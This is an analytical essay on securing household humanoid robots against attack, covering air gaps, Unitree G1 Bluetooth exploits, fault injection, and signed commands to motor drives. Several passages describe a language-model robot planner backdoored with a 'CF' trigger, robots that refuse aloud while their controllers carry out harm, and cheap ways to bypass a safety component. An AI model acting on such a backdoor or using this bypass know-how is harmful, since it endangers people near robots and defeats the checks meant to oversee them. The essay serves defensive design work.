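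The hardware column also applies only if an attacker has to work on each robot separately. If a maker puts the same secret key in every robot, an attacker who extracts it from one may be able to control the others over a network. Each robot after the first would then take only as much work as a software attack. A chip with firmware that accepts remote updates doesn't belong in the hardware column either, because an attacker with a stolen signing key can change the firmware across the whole fleet.

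### When nobody can change a bad rule

If a limit is built into a robot's hardware, neither attackers nor the maker can change it remotely. Suppose a designer builds the limit of 140 newtons for a sustained push on the chest into an arm's circuits. If the owner's heart later stops, the robot can't give chest compressions, which take several hundred newtons, and no update can add an exception. The maker could add an exception to a software limit, but an attacker might then trick the robot into using it.

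The cost model also applies to repairs. Assuming a repair costs £50,000 to develop, and then costs the maker as much per robot as an attack costs the attacker, correcting 1,000 robots costs £51,000 in software and £2.05 million in hardware. A security flaw in a permanent part is worse than a bad rule, because anyone who learns of the flaw can exploit it until the maker has replaced the part in every robot. Some owners never respond to recalls, and the man in the garage would have good reason to ignore one.

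Designers can reduce this drawback by using circuits only for simple rules that they don't expect to change, such as the greatest force an arm may exert. The judgement of what counts as an assault will need frequent correction, so it belongs in a program that the maker can update.

They can also make updates to that program require both a valid signature and somebody pressing a button inside the robot. A remote intruder who steals the signing key then can't install an update, and an owner who presses the button can't install one without a valid signature. Corrections would spread more slowly, because some owners would never press the button. For most home robots that seems acceptable, since a delayed correction leaves some robots with an old fault, while an intruder with a stolen key could otherwise turn every robot of the model against its household on the same day.

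A third possibility is to let remote updates tighten a limit but never loosen it. An attacker with the signing key could then make the robots weaker or useless, but not stronger. This works for a numerical limit, such as maximum torque, because it is easy to check which of two numbers is smaller. A program that recognises assaults can't be protected this way, because a new version might block more hugs but fewer chokeholds, and there is no simple way to check whether it is stricter than the old one.

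## What an air gap blocks and what still gets through

A remote intruder can use a stolen signing key only by getting a message to the robot. One way to prevent this is an air gap, which means building the robot with no network connection to the outside.

A maker can put an air gap between the robot and the internet, or between the safety component and the robot's own AI. The two gaps block different attacks, so a buyer told that a safety component is "air-gapped" should ask what it is cut off from.

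### Cutting off the robot or only the component

An intruder in another country can't reach a robot that has no internet connection. The maker loses remote access too, so 1X couldn't steer a disconnected NEO from an office, and nobody could pressure the company into loosening every robot's rules overnight. The planner would also have to run on a computer inside the robot instead of in a data centre.

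Even when the robot is disconnected, a corrupted AI inside it may still be able to tamper with the safety component. Designers can't completely cut the connection between the two, because the component has to receive the commands it checks. They can use a one-way link, which physically allows data to travel in only one direction. A common type is an optical fibre with a light source at one end and a light sensor at the other. The sensor can't emit light, so no software change can make it send anything back.

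If the link runs only from the AI to the component, the AI can't read the component's memory or receive its reasons for refusing. But whoever controls the AI still chooses what to send, and a carefully built message might exploit a bug in the program that reads it. A fixed format removes most of this danger. With 16 bits for each of the H2's 31 degrees of freedom, every command is 496 bits long. If every combination of those bits counts as a valid command, nobody can send a malformed one. A plan written in words is much harder to restrict in this way.

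Several ways in stay open:

| Way in | Robot has no internet connection | Component is isolated from the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder on the internet | Closed | Can take over the AI, but not the component |
| Bluetooth or other short-range radio | Open | Can take over the AI, but not a component without a radio |
| Maintenance tool | Open | Open if the tool connects to the component |
| Update carried by hand | Open | Open if the component accepts updates |
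| AI model altered before delivery | Open | Can corrupt the plan, but not the component |
| Chip altered before delivery | Open | Open if the chip is in the component |
| Deceived camera or other sensor | Open | Open if the component relies on that sensor |

### The Bluetooth takeover of the Unitree G1

An offline robot can still use Bluetooth to connect to its setup app. In August 2026, the security researcher Olivier Laflamme published a method for taking complete control of a Unitree G1 from Bluetooth range. According to *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026), the robot gave an encrypted key to any nearby device that requested it. Only Unitree's cloud service could decrypt the key, but it did so for anyone with a free account, without checking who owned the robot. Laflamme used the key and other flaws to take control of the computer that runs the robot's movement.

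Keeping the robot off the internet would probably not have prevented this attack. The attacker's own device contacted the cloud service, and the attacker could then make the robot join a Wi-Fi network he controlled.

The Bluetooth flaw affects the G1 EDU, a separate model from the basic G1, with firmware up to version 1.5.2, according to *CVE-2026-76640* (2026) from INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity agency. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76639* (2026) describes another flaw that gives anyone on the robot's local network the same control without logging in. VulnCheck's *Unitree G1 EDU 1.5.2 BLE GATT RCE via WiFi Provisioning Stack* rates the Bluetooth flaw's severity at 7.7 out of 10. That score includes only damage to the robot's computer and records no effect on anything else, even though the computer controls a heavy machine that could walk into a child.

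The G1 could be turned into a weapon because someone who controls its movement computer can do much more than stop it. Laflamme warned that an intruder could tamper with the robot's movement and "disable collision detection and other safety checks". The intruder would also have controlled any safety component running as a program on the same computer. A component with its own processor and no radio could have kept checking every command.

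Bluetooth's short range limits an attacker to robots near him, unless one robot can infect the next. IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* reported an earlier Bluetooth flaw in two Unitree robot dogs and two humanoids that could let an infection spread this way. Laflamme tested whether his own attack spreads on only two G1s in one room. Household humanoids are probably still too far apart to infect one another, but dozens in one warehouse could be close enough.

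Unitree added the missing ownership check to its cloud service in July 2026, before Laflamme published. *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that after this change an attacker needed either the key or an account linked to the robot. The check stops a stranger but not the man in the garage, who has an account linked to his own robot. *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (Modern Robotics & A.I., 2026) reports that firmware released on 1 September also blocks the attack, though Laflamme hasn't checked it.

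Modern Robotics & A.I. also describes a new database of flaws in robots, drones and their AI software. Of 1,134 flaws its compilers assessed, attackers could exploit 897, or 79%, over a network or from nearby, and only 8 required them to touch the hardware. This suggests that closing off networks and radios would remove most known attacks. But researchers may report few hardware flaws because they look for them less often, or because they assume that anyone with physical access can alter a robot.

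### What people carry past the gap

Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz kept its control systems off the internet, but engineers and contractors brought in laptops and memory sticks. These probably carried in Stuxnet, a program that security companies discovered in 2010 and that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel. It searched for the controllers of the plant's centrifuges, the fast-spinning cylinders that separate uranium.

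Ralph Langner, a German control-systems specialist who analysed the code, found that an early version of Stuxnet attacked the system that protected the centrifuges. It closed valves to raise the pressure and replayed 21 seconds of recorded normal readings to hide this. A later version changed the speed of the rotors. Outside analysts estimate that Stuxnet destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges.

The attackers therefore made the plant damage its own machines, though not harm people. In the early version, they used the protection system to do this. Closing a valve is normally protective, but closing it at the wrong moment was destructive, as cutting a biped's power is on the stairs. Replaying sensor readings worked because the readings passed through a controller that the attackers had taken over. A robot's safety component should therefore have at least some sensors wired directly to it.

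People can also load files onto a robot by hand. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) warned that an unauthorised person could alter Unitree's update files and that the robots might then trust them, because attackers could obtain the key material protecting the files. INCIBE knew of no published method for getting an altered file into the update process, but an owner who installs one on purpose doesn't need such a method. The countermeasure is to require the maker's digital signature on every update.

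NIST's *CVE-2026-27509* (2026) describes a flaw that let an attacker tie their own code to a button on the hand controller of Unitree's Go2 robot dog. The code ran with full privileges whenever someone pressed the button. The link between code and button survived a restart, so disconnecting the robot from the network after such an attack would not remove it.

In 2017, attackers also used a maintenance computer to reach the safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. These were Triconex controllers, made by Schneider Electric, meant to shut the plant down if the process became dangerous. The attackers moved through the plant's network to the computer that engineers used to program the controllers. A key switch on a controller can block new programs, but staff had left it in the position that allows them.

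The attackers loaded a program that investigators named Triton. In August 2017, a controller's redundant processors disagreed during a check, and the controller shut down part of the plant. Nobody was hurt. FireEye, the security company that investigated, thought the attackers had caused the shutdown by accident while trying to gain the ability to do physical damage. If they had stayed hidden, they could have made the controllers ignore a dangerous pressure and then used the plant's other systems to create one. The equivalent attack on a robot would stop the safety component from blocking a blow that the planner orders.

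The shutdown protected people because a chemical plant has a fairly safe state to shut down into, and a two-legged robot often doesn't have one. The key switch protects the machine only while the person in charge wants it protected, and the same is true of a button inside a robot that authorises updates.

### A planner with a hidden trigger

A robot can also arrive with the attack already installed. *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers* (DeGeurin, 2026) describes an experiment at Binghamton University in which researchers planted a secret trigger, the letters "CF", in a language model that planned a kitchen robot's work. When someone asked the robot to bring an apple to the cutting board and cut it, the model normally planned the steps to do so, but when the same request ended in "CF", the robot cut a replica of a human hand.

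The attacker chose this harm, and an air gap wouldn't have kept the trigger out, because it came in an ordinary request. The attacker also doesn't need access to the finished robot if he can alter the model before the maker installs it. Van Wonderen (2026), in *How AI can hijack robots to attack users*, quotes one of the researchers, Adnan Siraj Rakin, who warned that many robotics companies don't train their own language models and might use a third party's. After delivery, anyone who knows the trigger only has to say it near the robot, or get a member of the household to say it.

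The Binghamton team also built PROTEA, a second language model that checks whether each step of a plan serves the robot's goal. PROTEA tracks where objects are as the plan proceeds. In one of the team's examples, a robot puts somebody's lifesaving medicine in a cardboard box. That may be harmless until the robot does something with the box, so PROTEA needs a record of what is inside.

PROTEA must receive the robot's goal, which could give an attacker a way to influence it. If the maker bought both language models from the same supplier, the checker might contain the same trigger as the other model. A checker that never receives the request avoids this danger, but it can't compare the cut with the owner's request for an apple. It would have to block the cut based only on the hand under the knife.

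The safety component should also evaluate what the robot is about to do and ignore what the robot says. The Robot Report describes experiments, called BadRobot, in which robots refused a dangerous command aloud while their motion controllers carried it out.

### When the component's own sensors deceive it

Even an isolated component needs sensors, and an air gap can't block what an attacker places in front of them. The Robot Report mentions an attack in which a specially designed patch, placed in a camera's view, cut a vision-language-action model's task success rate to zero. In another, a single image froze the model's decisions.

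Those attacks only stopped robots from working. Deceiving the safety component could be worse. If it misclassifies a person as a piece of furniture, it may allow a strike that an attacker has caused the planner to propose.

A designer can give the component two kinds of sensor that are hard to fool in the same way, such as a camera and a radar, and have it stop the robot whenever they disagree. An attacker then has to fool both sensors to cause harm, but can still stop the robot by fooling one.

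### Princeton's Asimov Box

The most developed proposal for isolating a checker from a robot's AI is the Asimov Box, which Glaser and colleagues presented at Princeton University in April 2026. It divides the robot's control system into two sides. On the "black side", a language model receives the user's request and writes a sequence of commands to fulfil it. These travel over a one-way link to the "red side", where a checker evaluates them only against the rules. The checker never receives the user's request, so the user can't directly prompt it to make an exception. It can pass the commands to the robot's actuators, amend them or drop them.

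The checking program, KnowDanger, combines several existing methods. One, called KnowNo, keeps a list of possible answers to a question, such as what an object is. Engineers tune the list on examples so that it contains the right answer with a chosen probability, say 90%:

P(the right answer is on the list) ≥ 0.9

If several answers remain, a second method uses stored knowledge to discard the unreasonable ones. KnowNo would normally ask a person for help with any remaining doubt, but here that person may be the adversary. KnowDanger can order a physical test instead. It runs the test only if the value of the information exceeds the cost of getting it:

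probability that the test changes the decision × importance of the change > cost of the test

The team demonstrated this with Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics, and two metal cubes, one of aluminium and one of uranium. The request was to put "the metal cube" in a shipping container. A scale and a Geiger counter, which detects radiation, were available for tests. A 5-centimetre cube would weigh about 340 grams in aluminium and 2.4 kilograms in uranium, so weighing it is an easy and nearly conclusive test. A tungsten cube would weigh about as much as the uranium one, but the Geiger counter could tell them apart. KnowDanger lets the robot carry out a plan that it verifies as safe. It silently drops a plan that it finds unsafe or can't verify.

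Measuring an object is a good defence against a user who lies about it, but it works best for objects with a physical signature, and a scale can't distinguish a hug from a chokehold. The 90% guarantee holds only if new situations resemble the examples used for tuning, and an attacker can choose unusual situations. A corrupted planner can learn less from a silent refusal than from an explained one, although its cameras may still show that the robot hasn't moved.

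A one-way link protects the checker's input but does not limit its output. KnowDanger can send the robot to weigh a cube, and the Asimov Box can amend commands, so someone who took control of the checker could probably move the robot. The box therefore protects better against a deceitful user than against an attacker who reaches the checker itself.

The team has demonstrated the algorithm, but the two-sided box with its one-way link is so far only a design. The Keller Center at Princeton, which chose the project for funding, wrote that the team "will develop a prototype". Princeton SGS's *The Lab* already describes the box as "a robust defense against misuse", but a demonstration with two cubes is too little evidence for that claim.

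The division into two sides comes from nuclear disarmament, where inspectors want to confirm that a warhead is real but its owner wants to keep the design secret. Philippe, Barak and Glaser (2015) describe the traditional solution, an "information barrier" that lets inspectors measure a secret object without seeing the data. One such device, the Trusted Radiation Identification System, has a red side and a black side, and the two parties supply complementary parts of the device.

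Each party worries that the other has rigged the device. In Princeton Engineering's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019), Glaser warned that a country which builds the machine and controls the inspection "can design a machine that always gives you a green light". His group therefore used a 1970s processor, because its makers could hardly have rigged it for a purpose nobody had yet thought of. Using such an old processor in a robot's safety component could also guard against a chip altered before delivery, but it could check only simple limits and would be far too slow to recognise an assault.

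Nuclear inspections also depend on both parties watching the device. The owner of a household robot can be alone with it all weekend.

### What isolation costs

An internet connection lets a maker correct a flaw quickly. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that a certificate taken from one Shark robot vacuum could be used to command others through the cloud, including the cameras on some models. SharkNinja, the manufacturer, fixed this in its cloud service, so owners didn't have to install anything. Vacuums without a connection would not have had this flaw, but somebody would have had to bring the fix for any other flaw to each machine.

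That wait can be long. If half of the owners who haven't yet installed a fix do so each month, about 156 of 10,000 disconnected robots would still have the flaw after six months, and attackers could have learned where to look from the published fix. But a connection helps only if the maker writes fixes. In the database of flaws, only about half of the 255 robot entries had confirmed evidence of a fix.

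Disconnected robots also can't learn from one another. Suppose a component wrongly blocks a certain movement once in 10,000 days of use. One household would see the mistake about once in 27 years, but a connected fleet of 10,000 robots would record it about once a day, and the maker could use those records to correct the component in every robot. A one-way link out of the house would let the maker collect the records without giving an intruder a way in, but it might also send out video of the family.

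For most households, isolating only the component seems better than isolating the whole robot. The planner can stay connected, receive updates and learn from other robots, and an intruder who takes it over still has to get commands past the component. However, someone has to carry the component's own updates to it by hand, and in most homes that will be the owner.

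## What a person with the robot in hand can do

An owner who installs updates to the safety component by hand can also open the component. He can try to corrupt it so that it approves actions it should refuse, or he can bypass it so that it still works but has no influence on the motors.

### Seven physical attacks

Suppose the safety component is a gate between the motion controller and the drives, and the man in the garage has already prompted the planner to generate a plan for hitting his brother.

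Someone with the robot in hand can deceive the safety component's sensors by putting something in front of its cameras or feeding a false signal into their wiring, so that the component mistakes a person for an object. He can also override the component's decision by finding the wire or single bit of memory that carries it and holding that at "permitted". Or he can change the component's code, which usually means getting past secure boot (the chip's signature check at start-up) or stealing the maker's signing key.

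Other attacks do not require the component's secrets. A person with the robot can replace the component with a part that approves everything, wire around it so that the controller's commands reach the drives directly, or replace the drives with ones controlled by their own computer.

A person who has the robot can also fasten a weapon to its arm without altering the electronics. If the component keeps the hand at least 15 centimetres from people's faces, a 20-centimetre blade in that hand can still reach a face while the component works as designed.

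### Behind the chest cover of a Unitree G1

Mayoral-Vilches (2025), in *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*, took apart a Unitree G1 to see what an attacker would find. The main circuit board was behind the chest cover. It held the main processor under a large heatsink, the working memory and storage, a Wi-Fi and Bluetooth module, the power circuits and the motor driver circuits. Someone with the robot in hand therefore has to remove only one cover to reach its main computer and much of the electronics that moves its body.

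Rows of plug-in connectors join the board to the rest of the robot. They make repairs easier but also let an attacker insert a device or inject a false signal. Several critical chips had no tamper-evident packaging, and the robot had no hardware security module, a separate chip built to keep keys secret even from someone who has opened the robot.

The main processor is a general-purpose chip from the Chinese company Rockchip. Mayoral-Vilches lists five weaknesses in the chip and the software around it, and rates two of them critical. One is in secure boot, which has little public documentation. People who have reverse-engineered part of it say it has gaps that an attacker could exploit. The other critical weakness is in some versions of the program that loads the operating system. Someone who alters the robot's storage could make that program run untrusted code before the signature check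 begins.

He rates a third flaw as high severity because it could corrupt memory and perhaps give a hostile program more privileges. The other two are less serious. One could let a program already on the robot crash part of the camera system. The other is poor documentation of the processor's protected area, which makes setup mistakes more likely.

He concludes from this that someone with physical access "could potentially" extract the firmware and keys, load malicious code at start-up, or work out secrets from the processor's electrical activity. These are reasonable inferences from the hardware and published flaws, but a list of possible attacks is weaker evidence than a completed one. He withheld how he got into the robot's software.

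He thought better of the software, and called its security "likely the most complex and elaborate" he knew of in a commercial robot. The G1 sets new passwords each time it starts and encrypts its configuration files in two layers. One layer uses the same key in every G1, and he found that key in under 0.02 seconds. The other depends on identifiers in each robot's hardware, and he couldn't fully break it. When he compared the G1 with other robots, he still credited it with having no hard-coded secrets, despite the shared key.

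This encryption hides the robot's settings but doesn't prevent anyone from unplugging a cable. A safety component fitted to a board like this one would presumably plug in like the other parts, so a person with the robot in hand could unplug it too.

### What the survey of humanoid security leaves out

Surve and colleagues sorted 39 attacks and 35 defences into seven layers, from hardware to conversation with people. Five of the attacks are physical: rewriting firmware, biasing a sensor, manipulating the power supply, sabotaging a part before it reaches the robot, and listening to the gears to work out what the robot is doing.

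Most of the evidence comes from machines other than humanoid robots. In one case, researchers put altered firmware on an industrial robot's handheld control unit, which didn't check firmware for a signature. The altered firmware survived a restart and misled the operator about what the robot was doing. In another case, researchers altered the design file of a 3D-printed drone propeller. The weakened propeller passed a visual inspection and then broke in flight.

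The five physical defences are secure boot, duplicate joint sensors, cut-outs that disconnect the power, damping that muffles the gears, and tamper-evident meshes. A mesh is the most useful against someone opening the case. It covers the electronics with fine conductive tracks, and a circuit measures their resistance. Cutting or drilling through the mesh changes the resistance, and the device can then shut down.

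The survey also gives success rates for deceiving sensors, often without opening the robot. One attack on lidar, which measures distances with laser light, had a 92.7% success rate at removing most of a target obstacle from the sensor's data, and could hide moving pedestrians. Stickers fooled an object detector in 85.9% of video frames in the laboratory but only 40.2% outdoors. The survey reports that one defence, which compares successive lidar frames, caught more than 98% of spoofed (fake) objects, but the brother needs protection against attacks that hide a real person.

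To compare robots, Surve and colleagues estimated what share of possible attacks each robot's defences cover, weighting each attack by its likelihood and impact. Agility's Digit scored 79.5%, the Unitree G1 EDU 48.9% and SoftBank's social robot Pepper 39.9%. They worked from datasheets and official documents, and they warn against using the scores to rank robots with very different abilities. However, they found a "consistent weakness of the physical layer".

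Their formula for combining defences is

coverage = 1 − (1 − e₁) · (1 − e₂) · …

where each e is the share of an attack that one defence stops. Two defences that each stop half of an attack together stop 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 75% of it. That assumes the defences fail independently of each other. If the man in the garage connects new drives to the motors, secure boot, signed updates and encryption all stop mattering at the same moment.

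None of the 39 attacks consists of wiring around a safety part, replacing the drives or attaching a weapon to the robot. A robot that scored 100% could therefore still be easy for its owner to turn into a weapon.

### What it costs to break a protected chip

Someone who wants to corrupt the component usually has to defeat a chip's security. A common method is fault injection, which briefly disturbs the chip so that it skips or garbles a check. The disturbance can be a dip in the supply voltage, an electromagnetic pulse or a flash of laser light.

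The equipment for causing faults in a processor can be cheap. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026), a study of attacks on cars, puts it at tens of dollars for voltage faults and a few hundred for electromagnetic ones. The study also warns that a safety certificate is no protection by itself. Researchers have used faults to successfully attack car processors that are certified to the highest automotive safety level and whose cores check each other's results. Engineers design such checks for accidental faults, but an attacker can choose where and when to cause one.

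Ledger's *Is Your Smartphone's Hardware Safe?* (2025) describes an attack on a recent MediaTek phone processor. Ledger sells devices for storing cryptocurrency keys, so it has an interest in showing that phones are insecure, but it describes the work in detail. Its engineers began in February 2025 and had complete control of the chip by early May. After that, they could make about one attempt a second, and between 0.1% and 1% of attempts worked, so breaking in would take between 100 seconds and 17 minutes on average.

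MediaTek replied that such attacks were out of scope because it had designed the chip for consumer products, not for uses such as finance. A household robot is a consumer product, and its maker may well choose a similar chip.

Attacks on memory have become cheaper still. Some server processors encrypt the data they keep in separate memory chips, so that even the server's owner can't read it. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built a device that sits between the processor and a memory module and records the traffic. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. They built theirs for less than $1,000, using second-hand parts, tweezers and a simple soldering iron.

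The device works because these processors always encrypt the same data at the same address in the same way. An attacker can't read the data directly, but he can recognise when a value repeats. The team recovered a secret key by matching such repetitions during a calculation that used it. A server uses this key to prove to outsiders that it is genuine and protected, so an unprotected machine with the key could pass as a protected one. A related device from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham cost less than 50 euros, and the university says such an attack can leave no trace.

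Intel says an update can't fix this in current processors, according to Chuang and colleagues. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD also announces no fix, because it considers physical attacks out of scope. *TEE Anchor* (2026) notes that an older Intel design for consumer machines resisted this kind of attack because its encryption changed with every write.

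A robot maker can keep the component's program and keys inside one chip, which leaves no external memory to tap. That should be practical for a component that enforces limits on force and speed. It is much harder for one that must recognise an assault on camera, because a vision model may need more memory than a small chip contains.

Chips designed to resist faults take longer to break. In August 2024, Raspberry Pi, the British maker of small computers, offered $10,000 to anyone who could extract a secret from its new microcontroller, which has built-in detectors for voltage faults. Nobody succeeded in the first month, so the company doubled the prize and extended the deadline to the end of the year. According to Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency*, four entrants then succeeded, and a team the company had hired found a fifth attack. *Security through Transparency*, by Muench, Cullen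 and colleagues, describes all five. Muench's took him several months. Raspberry Pi concluded that it had overestimated how well its detectors worked and how much laser attacks cost.

The company then hardened the chip, but Plin (2026) broke one of the hardened versions in *Shoot on (Core)Sight*. He needed equipment worth about $250,000 and had to damage the chip's packaging to expose the silicon. He found where to aim the laser by photographing the faint light that the chip's circuits emit, which took about 11 hours for each of five comparisons.

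The chip Plin attacked stores the rule "no debugging" in eight copies and enforces it if at least three are intact. Plin left all eight intact and used the laser to switch on two bits elsewhere in the chip that override the rule, which gave him access to the processor. The designer of a safety component could make a similar mistake by storing "never strike a person" in eight copies but leaving the final "permitted" signal in a single unprotected bit.

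A good chip can resist attack for longer than many robots will last. Schneier on Security's *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* (2026) reports a successful fault attack on the console more than a decade after its release. The attack works only on the original model, and TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* (2026) describes it as very hard to repeat at home.

But software is starting to replace some of the skill. *GlitchLab* (2026) describes a program that automatically searches for faults that work. In one test on a password-protected device, both of the program's search strategies got the device to accept a wrong password in every run, while two existing search methods never succeeded within the same search budget.

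### Why bypassing is easier than corrupting

The table summarizes the seven attacks, assuming that the component is a gate and that nothing else in the robot checks whether it is present. The effort listed for replacing parts, rewiring and fitting weapons is an estimate, because published work mostly covers chips, software and sensors.

| Attack | Skill, time and equipment | Known defence | Robot afterwards |
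|---|---|---|---|
| Deceive the sensors | Expert preparation, then sometimes only a printed sticker | Different kinds of sensor that have to agree | Unguarded while the deception lasts, or stopped if the sensors disagree |
| Force the "permitted" signal | A $250,000 laser laboratory for a comparable fault in a hardened chip, but basic electrical skill for an exposed wire | A coded signal that changes constantly, so that a fixed voltage can't imitate it | Unguarded |
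| Change the code or steal the keys | Often months for the first expert, then minutes for each similar chip; equipment from tens of dollars | Secure boot, a fault-resistant chip and a different key in each robot | Unguarded, or under the attacker's command if the chip can compose commands |
| Replace the component | Little skill if it plugs in and someone sells a substitute | Parts that recognise each other | Unguarded, or under the attacker's command if the new part sends its own commands |
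| Wire around it | Basic electrical skill, perhaps a weekend | Drives that refuse commands the component hasn't approved | Unguarded |
| Replace the drives | Good knowledge of motor control, and new electronics for each joint | Motors and drives that are hard to separate | Under the attacker's command |
| Fix a weapon to the body | Household tools | Sensors that notice an unfamiliar object or load on the arm | Unguarded against the weapon |

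An "unguarded" robot does whatever its planner and motion controller tell it to. A person who has already persuaded the planner to strike someone doesn't need to do anything else to make the robot carry out the attack.

To install a false program in a well-made safety component, an attacker with the robot in hand has to forge a signature, steal a key or disturb a chip at the right spot and moment. If the robot's drives accept any command in the right format, he can instead wire around the component, which requires finding the cable that carries the commands but not knowing a key.

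The cost of removing the robot's protection is therefore that of the cheapest route:

cost of defeating the protection = the smaller of (cost of corrupting, cost of bypassing)

If corrupting the component costs $250,000 but bypassing it costs $50 in wire and connectors (an invented figure), an attacker can defeat the protection for $50, even if the manufacturer makes the chip four times as hard to break.

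Breier and Hou apply the same idea in their method for cars. If a simpler attack would do the same damage, they treat a sophisticated attack on the chip as irrelevant and don't ask for specialist tests of it. Attackers often use functions that the maker built for its own engineers. Of the ten published attacks on car components that Breier and Hou examined, seven used a debugging, programming, start-up, diagnostic or update function, while only four attacked a cryptographic calculation.

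A hardened chip is still worth having. It supports the component claim by making the component hard to take over and use for harm. It also protects keys that could open other robots, and prevents tampering that leaves every wire in place and could go unnoticed for months. But it does almost nothing for the robot claim until the rest of the robot depends on it. If the drives won't turn without proof that the genuine component has approved a command, the man needs the component's keys, and the price of breaking the chip matters again.

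He can get round even that arrangement by replacing the drives with his own, which won't require proof. This is much more work than moving a cable, because he has to fit a new drive to every joint and the robot needs new software to keep its balance. He could replace the drives in only one arm, but the legs would still have to work with that arm, and the robot's existing software may no longer recognise it.

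### Ten minutes or every weekend

One reply is that few people who want to misuse a robot have the time or skill to do it. The visitor with ten minutes seems to support that view, since he can't spend three months studying a chip.

The attacker can study a robot of the same model at home first, though. *Glitch in the Sky* (2026) considers an attacker who works out an attack on a drone using an identical flight controller, builds it into a small circuit board and hides the board inside the victim's drone. The board draws power from the drone and injects the fault by itself. The attacker then needs access to the victim's drone only to install the board.

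Going by Ledger's figures, a visitor who had to attack a chip on the spot could make about 600 attempts in ten minutes. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of working, his chance of success is 1 − 0.999^600, or about 45%. At 1% per attempt, he is almost certain to succeed. But Ledger's engineers had already removed the phone's circuit board and connected it to laboratory equipment, and a visitor would use up much of his ten minutes doing the same.

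Fast attacks may also require preparation. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) quotes a description of TEE.fail as a "three-minute attack", but the attacker must already have compromised the core of the server's operating system.

Some people won't need to open the robot's case. Posch (2026) reports in *The Dark Side Of Unitree Robot Dogs* that the musician and video maker Benn Jordan got a Unitree robot dog to run commands typed into the Wi-Fi password field.

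The visitor is at a disadvantage because the robot must look normal when he leaves. Breier and Hou judge that a stranger can rarely remove a car's control unit and put it back unnoticed. This could be harder still with a robot that had a tamper mesh that works even when the power is off, and that warned its owner when someone opened the cover. If the maker also fixes published flaws promptly, most visitors with only ten minutes will probably fail.

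A warning to the owner is useless when the owner is the attacker. Breier and Hou write that analysts easily overlook this attacker because they expect an owner to harm only himself. They point out that an owner who defeats a speed limiter or disables a safety monitor endangers others. An owner working in his garage probably can't afford to ruin many whole robots, but a spare safety component to practise on would presumably cost far less.

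His lack of skill does hold him back if he insists on breaking the chip himself. If Ledger's two engineers worked full-time for three months, they spent about 120 working days between them on the phone processor. An equally skilled man working alone and only at weekends would need well over a year, and most quarrels between brothers end sooner than that.

An attacker needs less skill if someone else has published a method, although Breier and Hou note that he still needs the same equipment. Thomas Roth, who helped run the Raspberry Pi contest, says in Raspberry Pi's *30000 badges and still no hack* that fault injection is now available to "essentially anyone with some basic skill". That seems exaggerated for hardened chips, given Plin's equipment, but it is fair for many ordinary ones.

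The time and skill needed to attack the chip are a good reason to expect few attacks on it, but not to expect few attacks on the robot. If the robot's drives accept commands from any source, someone who can rewire a car stereo may be able to bypass the chip in a weekend by moving a cable from one connector to another.

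## Making the robot stop working when the component is removed

Someone can bypass the component by moving a cable, because the drives execute any command in the right format. A maker can instead build drives that produce torque only for commands the component has approved. If someone then removes the component, the robot won't move.

### Permissions that expire

Suppose the motion controller sends each joint a new command 500 times a second. A command to the elbow would go through these steps:

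1. The motion controller writes a message containing the torque it wants, the name of the joint and a serial number that rises by one each time.
2. The component judges the command. If it accepts it, it computes a signature from the whole message and a secret key, and attaches the signature.
3. The elbow's drive checks the signature, and checks that the serial number is higher than the last one it accepted.
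4. If both are right, the drive applies the torque for at most 10 milliseconds. If no new permission arrives in that time, it stops driving the motor and damps the joint.

Each part of the message blocks a trick. If the signature didn't cover the torque, the man could get the component's permission for a gentle wave and attach it to a punch. The serial number prevents him from recording the permissions for a hard shove against a stuck door and replaying them when his brother is standing there. The joint's name prevents him from applying the knee's permission, which may allow much more torque, to the elbow. If every robot has its own keys, he can't use permissions from a second robot.

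Guessing a signature is impractical. If the drive checks 500 guesses a second, guessing a 64-bit signature would take about 580 million years on average, and a 32-bit one about 50 days. A correct guess would move one joint for a hundredth of a second.

The designer has to choose between two kinds of signature. The faster kind uses one secret key for both signing and checking, so an attacker who extracts the key from a drive can forge permissions. Giving each joint a different key limits the damage, because someone who extracts the elbow's key can move only the elbow. With the slower kind, the drive holds a public key that can check signatures but not make them. Stealing that key wouldn't let an attacker forge permissions, but he could try to overwrite it with one of his own.

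Signing also weakens the claim that the component can't be turned into a weapon. A gate can't compose commands, but a chip with signing keys could write a command and approve it, so an attacker who took over the chip could steer the robot. The drives can prevent this by requiring two signatures, one from the motion controller and one from the component. A captured component can then only approve or refuse what the controller has signed. A two-legged robot also needs a third signer to authorize the stored routine that lowers it to the floor, because it can fall when a drive loses its permissions.

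### Erasing the keys when someone opens the case

The man would target the keys next. If he can read them out of a chip, he can sign his own permissions, so the robot has to erase the keys before he can read them.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper about AI chips in data centres, describes how such a tamper response works. Besides a resistance mesh, it suggests measuring the capacitance (ability to hold electric charge) of a conductor that winds round the enclosure, which changes if someone cuts or drills through the conductor. Other sensors can detect radiation, lasers, disturbed voltages and sudden temperature changes. A battery keeps all the sensors running when someone disconnects the power.

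The paper also lists ways to destroy a chip permanently, such as discharging a large capacitor into it or igniting nanothermite, a material that burns extremely hot. Few families would want either in a household robot. Erasing the keys is enough for a robot, provided the drives are useless without them. Erasing the firmware would be weaker, because an attacker with one copy could restore every robot of that model, and one dishonest employee could leak it.

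A key derived from physical variations in a chip doesn't need a battery, which could run down if the robot spent a year in a cupboard. When an ordinary memory chip powers up, tiny manufacturing differences make some of its cells settle at 0 and others at 1. The pattern is nearly the same each time and differs from chip to chip. The chip can compute its key from this pattern whenever it starts, so it doesn't have to store the key while it is off. But opening the robot's case doesn't change the pattern, so the chip can still compute the key afterwards.

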